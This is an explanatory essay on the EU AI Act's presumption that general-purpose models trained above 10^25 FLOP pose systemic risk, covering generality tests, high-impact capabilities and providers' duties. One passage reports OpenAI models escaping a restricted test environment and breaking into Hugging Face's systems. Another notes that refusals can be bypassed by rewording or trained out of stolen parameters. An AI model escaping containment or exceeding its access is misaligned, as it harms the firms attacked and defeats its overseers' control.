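# Should large language models be presumed to pose systemic risk? The argument and the capability evidence

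## What is presumed, about which models, and with what consequences

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. One of its chapters governs general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. That chapter contains a legal presumption, a rule that takes a fact as established unless the party concerned shows the contrary. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it can do what the most advanced models can do. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, and its provider (the company or body that develops it and places it on the market) takes on extra duties. The provider may argue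 that its model is an exception.

In practice, the rule mostly concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of what the chapter covers.

### Models, training compute and benchmarks

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Before training, its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, hold random values. The developer's computers then feed it a passage, use the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and compare the result with what actually follows. An algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct word more probable. The computers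 repeat this over trillions of words. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers and on tasks with a score or a human rating, so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks instead of just continuing a text.

All of this is arithmetic, and one can count it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed, i.e. operations per second, and the two are easy to mix up.)

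The legal threshold is 10^25 operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak, so one chip would take a little over 300 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips working together would take about twelve days at full speed, but several weeks in practice, because chips in a large cluster rarely run at their peak. Training on this scale therefore requires an organisation that can buy or rent a large data centre.

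A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It might consist of several hundred mathematics problems, scored by the percentage answered correctly. Benchmarks measure what a finished model can do. The Act uses them as evidence of high-impact capabilities, along with training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train the model.

### Two tiers of duties

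The lower tier covers every general-purpose model on the Union market. As a rough test, the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the Union's executive body, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, though it allows exceptions above and below that threshold. Developers typically use about that much compute, according to the FAQ, to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by present standards. The threshold for the upper tier is a hundred times higher.

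Even a developer based outside the Union becomes a provider once it makes its model available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside a product. Most firms that adapt someone else's model do not become providers. In the Commission's interpretation, they do so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the provider of a lower-tier model must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model falls into the upper tier.

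The upper tier adds duties of a different character, which concern the model's possible effects on the world. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, there are four:

- **Model evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or assist with something harmful, and the provider must document the results.
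- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them, together with possible corrective measures, without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

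The harms at issue are large. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and threats to fundamental rights.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Most providers follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under the Act, a provider that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty, but the European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

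The Act has a separate category for "high-risk" AI systems. Even a simple program that sorts job applications can be high-risk because of what an employer uses it for. Systemic risk depends instead on a model's capabilities or impact, so a model can have it before anyone has decided how to use it.

### Three routes into the upper tier

A model can enter the upper tier in three ways under Article 51. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026:

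A model qualifies if appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks and other indicators, show that it has high-impact capabilities. There is no minimum amount of training compute. In principle, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would qualify if suitable tests showed that it matched the most capable models.

A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption applies without any testing, and a provider can often tell before training ends that its model will exceed the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. In the notification, it may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

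The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission says in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

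The Commission's FAQ combines the first two routes into a single "compute threshold condition". That is a fair description of how most models will enter the upper tier, but it obscures the fact that Article 51 makes capability decisive. Compute is an easily measured proxy for capability, which is hard to measure, and the Act requires the Commission to adjust the compute figure when technical progress makes that necessary.

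### Dates, powers and fines

The duties in both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year its AI Office, the department responsible for the Act, worked with providers informally. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models.

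The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, according to a law firm's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

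Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the substantive rules, refusing the Commission access to a model, and giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. The provider has a right to be heard before a fine is imposed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

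So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its first formal requests date from 24 August 2026, and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further detail about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a bulletin of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

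The Commission's powers are limited partly by which models the rules cover. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of the exclusion, it was unclear whether the rules applied to the incident, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The exclusion is in tension with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission also has few people to enforce the rules, since the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 staff according to the same New York Times report.

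### Two claims that people often confuse

"Large language models should be presumed to pose systemic risk" can mean two things.

The presumption can be read in two ways. The class-wide claim is that every large language model should be presumed to pose systemic risk, and each provider should have to show that its own model is harmless. The threshold claim is that the presumption should cover only models above a certain line, which the Act sets at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

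The Act adopts the threshold claim. A language model of one billion parameters will usually count as general-purpose, so its provider must document it and respect copyright, but the Act does not presume that the model poses systemic risk. Under a class-wide rule, the provider would also have to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, unless it persuaded the Commission to make an exception. If nothing else in the Act changed, open-source developers of language models would also lose their exemption from the documentation duties, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

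The class-wide claim and the threshold claim are easily confused. The Commission's FAQ states that "general-purpose AI models may present systemic risks" and only afterwards explains that the extra duties fall on a subset. Public debate distinguishes the claims even less clearly. Yet they need different evidence. If a test shows that the strongest model of the year can break into a well-defended computer network, this supports a presumption about models of that strength but is little evidence about a small model that runs on a phone. The existence of thousands of harmless small models is an objection to the class-wide claim but not to the threshold claim. Anyone who accepts the class-wide claim must also presume risk above the threshold, but the reverse does not hold.

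Strictly speaking, the Act presumes a model's capability from its compute. It then links capability to systemic risk through its classification rule and its definition of systemic risk, which ties such risk to high-impact capabilities. A person can therefore accept that 10^25 FLOP is a good sign of an advanced model and still doubt that advanced models endanger society.

### The argument in four premises

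The articles of the Act lay down rules and do not argue for them. The case for the presumption, put in its simplest form, runs:

1. Large language models are general-purpose: a single model can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products.
2. A large training budget indicates that a model has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.
3. Capabilities at that level bring risks on the scale of a society.
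4. Wrongly scrutinising a harmless model costs less than missing a dangerous one.

Therefore the law should presume that a large language model with a large enough training budget poses systemic risk, and leave it to the provider to show otherwise.

Premise 1 brings language models under the chapter on general-purpose models. It also explains how a single fault could spread, since many products may rely on the same model. Premise 2, a claim about measurement, links a number that a provider knows from its own records to a property that takes long and expensive testing to establish. Premise 3 moves from what a model can do to what might happen as a result.

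These three premises give a reason to worry about a model, but they do not settle who should have to prove what while the facts are uncertain. The argument needs premise 4 for that. Let *p* be the probability that a model above the line is dangerous, *M* the loss from missing a dangerous model, and *S* the loss from scrutinising a harmless one. Assume that scrutinising a dangerous model averts the harm. Scrutiny is then the better policy whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *S* / (*S* + *M*). If the two mistakes were equally bad, scrutiny would be the better policy only for models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as scrutinising a harmless one, a probability just above 1% is enough. Someone can therefore defend the presumption in this way without believing that most models above the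 line are dangerous.

A version of the argument that covered all language models would not need premise 2, because it would draw no line by training budget, but premise 3 would have to hold for models of every size. The argument would also depend much more on premise 4, since dangerous models presumably make up a far smaller share of all language models than of those with the largest training budgets.

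## When a language model counts as general-purpose

The first premise, that large language models are general-purpose, is partly a legal question, because the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers only models that meet the definition in Article 3(63). That definition requires a model to display "significant generality", to be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and to be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems or applications. It applies whether the provider offers the model as a download or as a paid online service.

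The integration condition excludes few models, because developers can connect almost any language model to other software. Only a model that its maker has locked into a single kind of device would clearly fail. The other two conditions are harder to apply, and they overlap. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act never defines "significant generality", so it is unclear whether a model that does many things within one field, such as the protein model ESM3, is general enough.

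According to recital 98, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with "self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the right answers come from the training data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word in a text.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) give a reason to connect this kind of training with generality. They explain that a model can fill gaps in arbitrary sentences only if it builds an internal representation of text, and that the model can then use this representation for many tasks it wasn't trained to do. A program that scores loan applications has no such extra abilities, so developers usually have to rebuild it for a new task.

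Tasks are hard to count because the number depends on how one describes them. Suppose a social media platform uses a language model to translate posts. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, ask whether the use is "social media", "translation" or the prediction of the next word. Under the last description, every language model has only one task. Any test of generality therefore has to either fix a level of description or avoid counting tasks.

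### The Commission's working rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, called an "indicative criterion", for whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission considered a precise list of tasks unworkable and wanted a test that a small company could apply itself. The criterion emphasises language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

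A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that misses it can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and presumed that a model above it was general-purpose unless the provider rebutted the presumption. The final text raised the threshold tenfold and replaced the lower tier's presumption with a rule of thumb, though the upper tier has a legal presumption.

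To justify the figure of 10^23, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. For most of the language models it multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six, an approximation for the operations that each parameter requires per token. Four of them show how the rule behaves:

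| Model in the guidelines | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as model C but falls below the Commission's compute threshold because its developer trained it on far less text. Recital 98 would reverse the result, since A has well over a billion parameters and C has fewer than a billion. The Commission presents its criterion as building on the recital, yet the two give different results for half the models in this table. Neither measures what A and C can do. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and says it may take benchmarks into account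 later.

The guidelines' examples of large but narrow models all use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose because transcription is all it does well. The same goes for models that only read text aloud, compose songs from lyrics, or fill in damaged parts of a picture. A chess program or a weather model does not meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. The Commission treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion, although the criterion mentions only images made from text.

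The chess example has real counterparts in AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 and which could only play Go. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) searched for every model above 10^23 FLOP, and these two were the earliest it found. A compute threshold alone would have classed them as general-purpose. By 2024, 69 of the 81 models found were language models, though a few of those handled program code or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The threshold now picks out mostly language models because those are what developers choose to build, so the language condition and the exceptions must separate general models from narrow ones.

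### Measuring generality directly

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, asked outside experts whether one could test for generality instead of inferring it. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of counting tasks by assessing abilities instead. From a list of 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from research on human intelligence, they choose the four they consider most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They concede that another selection would be defensible.

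To score a model on each, they use a procedure called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels. A language model first uses a written rubric to rate how much of each ability a test question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. An anagram, for instance, takes search and verbal skill but hardly any arithmetic. Then the model under test answers the questions. To measure its logical reasoning, the evaluators sort the questions by the level of logical reasoning they demand. They leave out any question that demands a higher level of some other ability, because the model might get it wrong for lack of that ability instead. The success rate falls as the level rises, and the model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which introduced the procedure, applied it to 16,108 questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B,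 for example, scored 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

The last step combines the domain scores into one number. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, while a harmonic mean punishes the weakness. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. Alternatively, a regulator could set a pass mark for each domain and require, say, three passes out of four. Burden and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models, all of them old by now. These are nine of the ordinary averages:

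| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 |

The number of models that count as general-purpose depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 15 models, eight qualify at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to the authorities, but they remark that 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, giving GPT-4o as an example. Their own table puts GPT-4o at 3.90, so it would fail. Llama-3.1-405B would fail too, although Meta reported training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold for the upper tier, where models are presumed to pose systemic risk. That tier covers only general-purpose models,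 so a pass mark of 4.0 would exclude Llama-3.1-405B despite its compute.

A pass mark of 4.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Act. Recital 98 treats a billion parameters as sufficient. Llama-3.2-1B has about that many and scores 1.61, so a pass mark consistent with the recital would have to be lower than 1.61. The scale's designers also intend level 3 to mean that about one person in 1,000 could solve the task, and level 4 one in 10,000, which is an odd standard for "competently". But nobody has fully established that these levels correspond to human performance, and checking the higher ones directly would take tens of thousands of test-takers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to estimate how the whole world population would have done, based on published results from school and reasoning tests.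 It reports small errors for the best version in a check against groups with known results, but the calibration still depends on a language model's estimate of how people perform.

More fundamentally, the combined score may not measure generality at all. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) distinguishes capability, which is how difficult a task a system can manage, from generality, which is how reliably it manages everything up to that difficulty. On this view, a system with modest capability can be thoroughly general. The results for the 15 models fit that description, because the ordinary and harmonic averages hardly differ (2.30 and 2.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.90 and 3.84 for GPT-4o). Most of the models perform at about the same level in all the domains tested, so the pass mark mainly sorts them by capability. The Act does require some capability, since a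 model must perform its tasks "competently". But if the bar for competence is high, the definition of a general-purpose model starts to duplicate the separate test for high-impact capabilities.

For now, the compute rule is much easier to apply, and it rarely gives a surprising answer for ordinary chatbots. ADeLe would be most useful near the 10^23 FLOP threshold, for a provider who wants to show that a model above it is narrow or a regulator who suspects that a model below it is general-purpose.

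### Does generality itself add to risk?

A general model ends up in many products, and this alone changes the pattern of harm. If a hundred products each use their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault, one product fails on average, and it is practically impossible for all hundred to fail together. If all hundred use a single model with a 1% chance of a fault that affects every product, the average is still one failure, but there is a 1% chance that all hundred fail at once. Generality makes this shared dependence possible. Its extent depends on how many products and people use the model, which the Act treats as a separate criterion.

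El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that generality creates security risks regardless of a model's reach. They say that a model meant for everything has to learn from a huge mixture of web data, in which private or deliberately corrupted material is hard to find, and that a model that accepts long and varied instructions gives attackers more ways to manipulate it. These weaknesses are real, but they come from the model's size and how developers train it. A very large translation model trained on the same web pages would share many of them.

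The argument from unforeseen uses is stronger. Someone who tests a loan-scoring program knows what goes in and what should come out. Wang and colleagues observe that a general model has no single task to test against and no natural limit to its inputs, so testers fall back on benchmarks that often bear little resemblance to what people do with the model. A provider can therefore miss a harmful use because nobody thought to look for it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo likewise expect safety guarantees to take longer as a system's range grows, but they also consider a system without gaps in its abilities more predictable, since users can rely on it for all the easy tasks.

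Generality also affects whether people can keep control of an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that risk generally rises with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and highly skilled, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive. This reasoning does not apply to deliberate misuse, because a narrow tool can be dangerous when its function is exactly what a malicious user needs.

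Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that because one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, its uses have no common risk for a regulator to address. In their view, the uses share only technical properties such as size and compute, which are poor indicators of harm, so rules based on them are broad but shallow. They would regulate uses and impacts instead. This is persuasive for hiring or legal work, where an employer or a law firm can be held responsible. It is less persuasive for someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, because no rule about proper use will restrain that person and the provider may be the only party able to act beforehand.

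Generality adds some risk, mainly by increasing the number of uses that testers cannot anticipate. How much it adds depends on how capable the model is in those uses. A small model that can draft emails, translate menus and explain homework, but does so poorly, is versatile, yet its unforeseen uses are unlikely to endanger a society.

Versatility is also common. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality, the range of tasks a model performs, from capability, so a general-purpose model can be far less capable than the best models of its time. The first premise is therefore true of most language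 models now on the market, which is a good reason to make their providers document them for the companies that build on them. But the premise cannot justify the upper tier, because it applies to a billion-parameter chatbot as much as to the strongest model in the world.

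## High-impact capabilities and systemic risk: what the two terms mean

Almost every language model is general-purpose, so the AI Act uses two defined terms, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, to pick out the few that belong in the upper tier. High-impact capabilities are defined by comparing a model with other models, while systemic risk is a kind of danger. These are separate ideas, though the Act ties them together so closely that they are easy to confuse. A mediocre model can do widespread harm while one of the best in the world endangers no one.

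### A standard that moves

Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Despite the name, the definition does not concern impact. A model can qualify without being the best, because it only has to match the most advanced models, which the definition refers to in the plural. The Act does not specify how closely a model must match them or on which tasks, so much depends on which benchmarks are used.

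The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, and it expects the required level to rise as models improve. A model that meets the definition now could therefore stop meeting it later, even if the model has not changed.

Meta released Llama-3.1-405B for anyone to download in July 2024, when it was one of the strongest models available. Its parameters have not changed since, so if it could help someone write malicious software then, it still can. But by late 2026 it is far behind the most advanced models, so by the definition it no longer has high-impact capabilities. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh call this a "moving target problem" and consider it perverse, because the model's risks and uses may not have changed.

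The moving standard has some justification, because the harm a model adds depends on what else is available. An attacker who can use a stronger model gains nothing from an old one. Defences also improve as software companies repair the flaws the old model could find. This argument is weaker when the providers of the strongest models refuse dangerous requests and block suspicious accounts. Nobody supervises a downloaded copy of an old model, so it may be the best model a malicious user can get to carry out those requests. Some targets also remain just as vulnerable over time, since people are no more resistant to a nerve agent in 2026 than they were in 2024.

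The definition can also err in the other direction, because some model is always the most advanced, however weak the field is. OpenAI's GPT-2, a leading language model of 2019, could write little more than a passable paragraph, but it would arguably have met a definition of this kind.

A relative standard is most useful for finding the models that people understand least. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the most advanced models may bring novel risks because they push the state of the art. That is a good reason to examine a model closely when it appears, but a weaker reason to stop watching it once a newer model overtakes it.

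A model may remain classified as posing systemic risk after more advanced models have overtaken it. The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it, and Llama-3.1-405B is well above it. A provider presents its arguments against classification when it notifies the Commission, which compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. The guidelines describe a procedure for later reassessment only for models that the Commission itself has designated, and the provider must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

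If progress slowed and ten models performed almost equally well for a year, the Commission would have to either treat all ten as the most advanced or draw an arbitrary line between them.

### The elements of systemic risk

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the code of practice, divides Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk into three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

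"Specific to" is the hardest phrase to interpret. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the law requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others, considering both the probability and the severity of the harm. This falls between a narrower and a broader reading. Counting only the types of harm that occur exclusively with the most advanced models would leave hardly any, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks and disinformation. The broader reading counts harm from any ability that the most advanced models happen to have, and it would include almost any harm because all language models can write text. The middle reading agrees with the Act's general definition of risk and with recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

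Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack on a country's power grid is 1%, and that an ordinary model raises it to 1.1% while a leading model raises it to 3%. Both models help attackers, but the leading model adds twenty times as much risk, so the risk is specific to its capabilities.

This reading leaves out harms such as false statements, or "hallucinations". Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated at a rate of 40% and the more advanced GPT-4 at 29%. If better models make fewer false statements, the risk is not specific to those models, however much such statements damage public debate. A better model's errors may be more convincing, and people may be more likely to act on them, but Hacker and colleagues see this as at best a limited basis for counting hallucinations as a systemic risk.

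It is also unclear whether a model's impact on the Union market must be economic. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society at large. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission need not wait for harm to occur. The Act may refer to the market because its legal basis is the Union's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that defines the market.

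For many harms, the choice makes little difference. A model that rates job applicants from one ethnic group too low violates their right to equal treatment and also causes an economic loss by keeping employers from hiring the best candidates. But the gradual loss of a shared factual basis for politics is much harder to describe as a market effect.

The definition determines which risks count as systemic, but it is not evidence that advanced models pose them. Researchers investigate that factual question through dangerous-capability tests and the study of incidents. Lawmakers have so far kept both definitions, and the European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other parts of Article 3 but not these.

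### What carries over from finance

The term "systemic risk" was established in banking long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose bank A owes bank B €8 billion, and B has €5 billion of capital to absorb losses. If A collapses and repays nothing, B fails too, and the banks that lent to B are then in trouble. Economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s found such cascades, with local failures bringing down banks elsewhere. Kaufman and Scott's widely cited definition, which Hacker and colleagues quote, contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts.

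Part of this carries over to AI, because many products can depend on one language model, and a bias in that model can distort hiring, credit and content moderation at the same time. This is more like many banks holding the same bad asset than a chain of defaults, but it is still a recognisable form of systemic risk. The requirement that harm can spread across the value chain covers it.

In finance, however, the danger lies mainly in the connections between institutions, whereas the AI Act ties it to the capabilities of a single model. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to help it make a pathogen, the result could be catastrophic even if no other AI system failed and no company that relied on the model noticed anything wrong. This case meets the definition only if "propagated at scale across the value chain" covers the spread of a dangerous ability into every product built on the model. The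 code of practice lists chain reactions only as a contributing characteristic, alongside speed and irreversibility, so a risk can be systemic without causing a chain reaction.

The Act's definition can exclude some risks that a financial regulator would recognise immediately. For example, if fifty investment firms use models from different providers, all trained on similar data, the models could all recommend selling when prices fall and turn the fall into a crash. None of the models would need to be especially advanced, and testing each one alone would not reveal the problem. Hacker and colleagues call this a multi-model risk, and they argue that a definition based on the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on systemic risk.

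They are right that the Act uses "systemic" in an unusual way. In the upper tier, it often means little more than "very large in scale". But they are objecting to the name and to what the definition omits. A law against catastrophic misuse of a single model may be worth having even if an economist would call the risk something else.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone place a model in the upper tier. On the literal reading, they do. Article 51(1) of the Act classifies a model if it meets "any of the following conditions", and the first condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 likewise says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has such capabilities. The Commission adopts this reading in its guidelines, and so does a study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection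 of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* on identifying the most capable models.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They note that the Act calls the category models "with systemic risk" and defines that term separately to include effects on the market and spread across the value chain. If capability alone decided classification, these elements would play no part in it. They also argue from the law's purpose that a leading model might pose no systemic risk, for instance because its safeguards were nearly perfect, and that classifying it on capability alone would require its provider to manage a risk that did not exist.

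Article 52(2) supports both sides. It allows a provider to argue that its model, although it meets the requirement, exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This provision would make no sense if high-impact capabilities and systemic risk always went together, and the European Commission acknowledges that there may be exceptions. It would also be unnecessary if the Commission had to establish the risk before a model could enter the upper tier. The best reading of the text is therefore a compromise in which high-impact capabilities are enough by default to place a model in the upper tier, but the absence of systemic risk is a ground for exempting it.

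The purpose of the upper tier supports the same conclusion. Providers find out whether a model presents systemic risks largely through the evaluations and risk assessments that Article 55 requires. If those duties began only after someone had shown that the risk existed, no one would be obliged to look for it beforehand.

The answer affects the burden of proof and the timing of the provider's extra duties. If capability were not sufficient, training compute above 10^25 FLOP would support only a presumption about capability, and the Commission might still have to show how the model could affect the Union market and how the harm could spread. On the literal reading, the provider has the extra duties as soon as its model qualifies, and they continue while the Commission considers any objections.

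The other is the role of safeguards. Suppose a leading model can explain how to make a dangerous virus but refuses to. Hacker and colleagues would allow sufficiently good safeguards to keep it out of the upper tier. The Commission would not, because it treats safeguards only as a way to fulfil the duties. The Commission has the better argument, because users sometimes find wording that gets past a refusal, and anyone who steals the parameters can train the refusals away. Safeguards therefore need regular testing, which the duties provide for. A model whose developer had removed virology from the training data would be a harder case. The Commission asks providers who contest a classification to describe how they selected their data, so the developer could present the gap as a limit on the model's capabilities instead of a safeguard.

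*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes combining the two considerations in a "dual-trigger framework" that uses capability tests and safety benchmarks. This would bring classification closer to actual risk. But the study describes the available safety benchmarks as still being developed, so for now the safety trigger would be much less reliable than the capability trigger.

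### Annex XIII and the case for counting users

When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or an estimate of it from cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
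- its impact on the internal market due to its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact due to its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption is much weaker than the one about compute, because it settles only one of the criteria the Commission weighs and does not by itself place the model in the upper tier.

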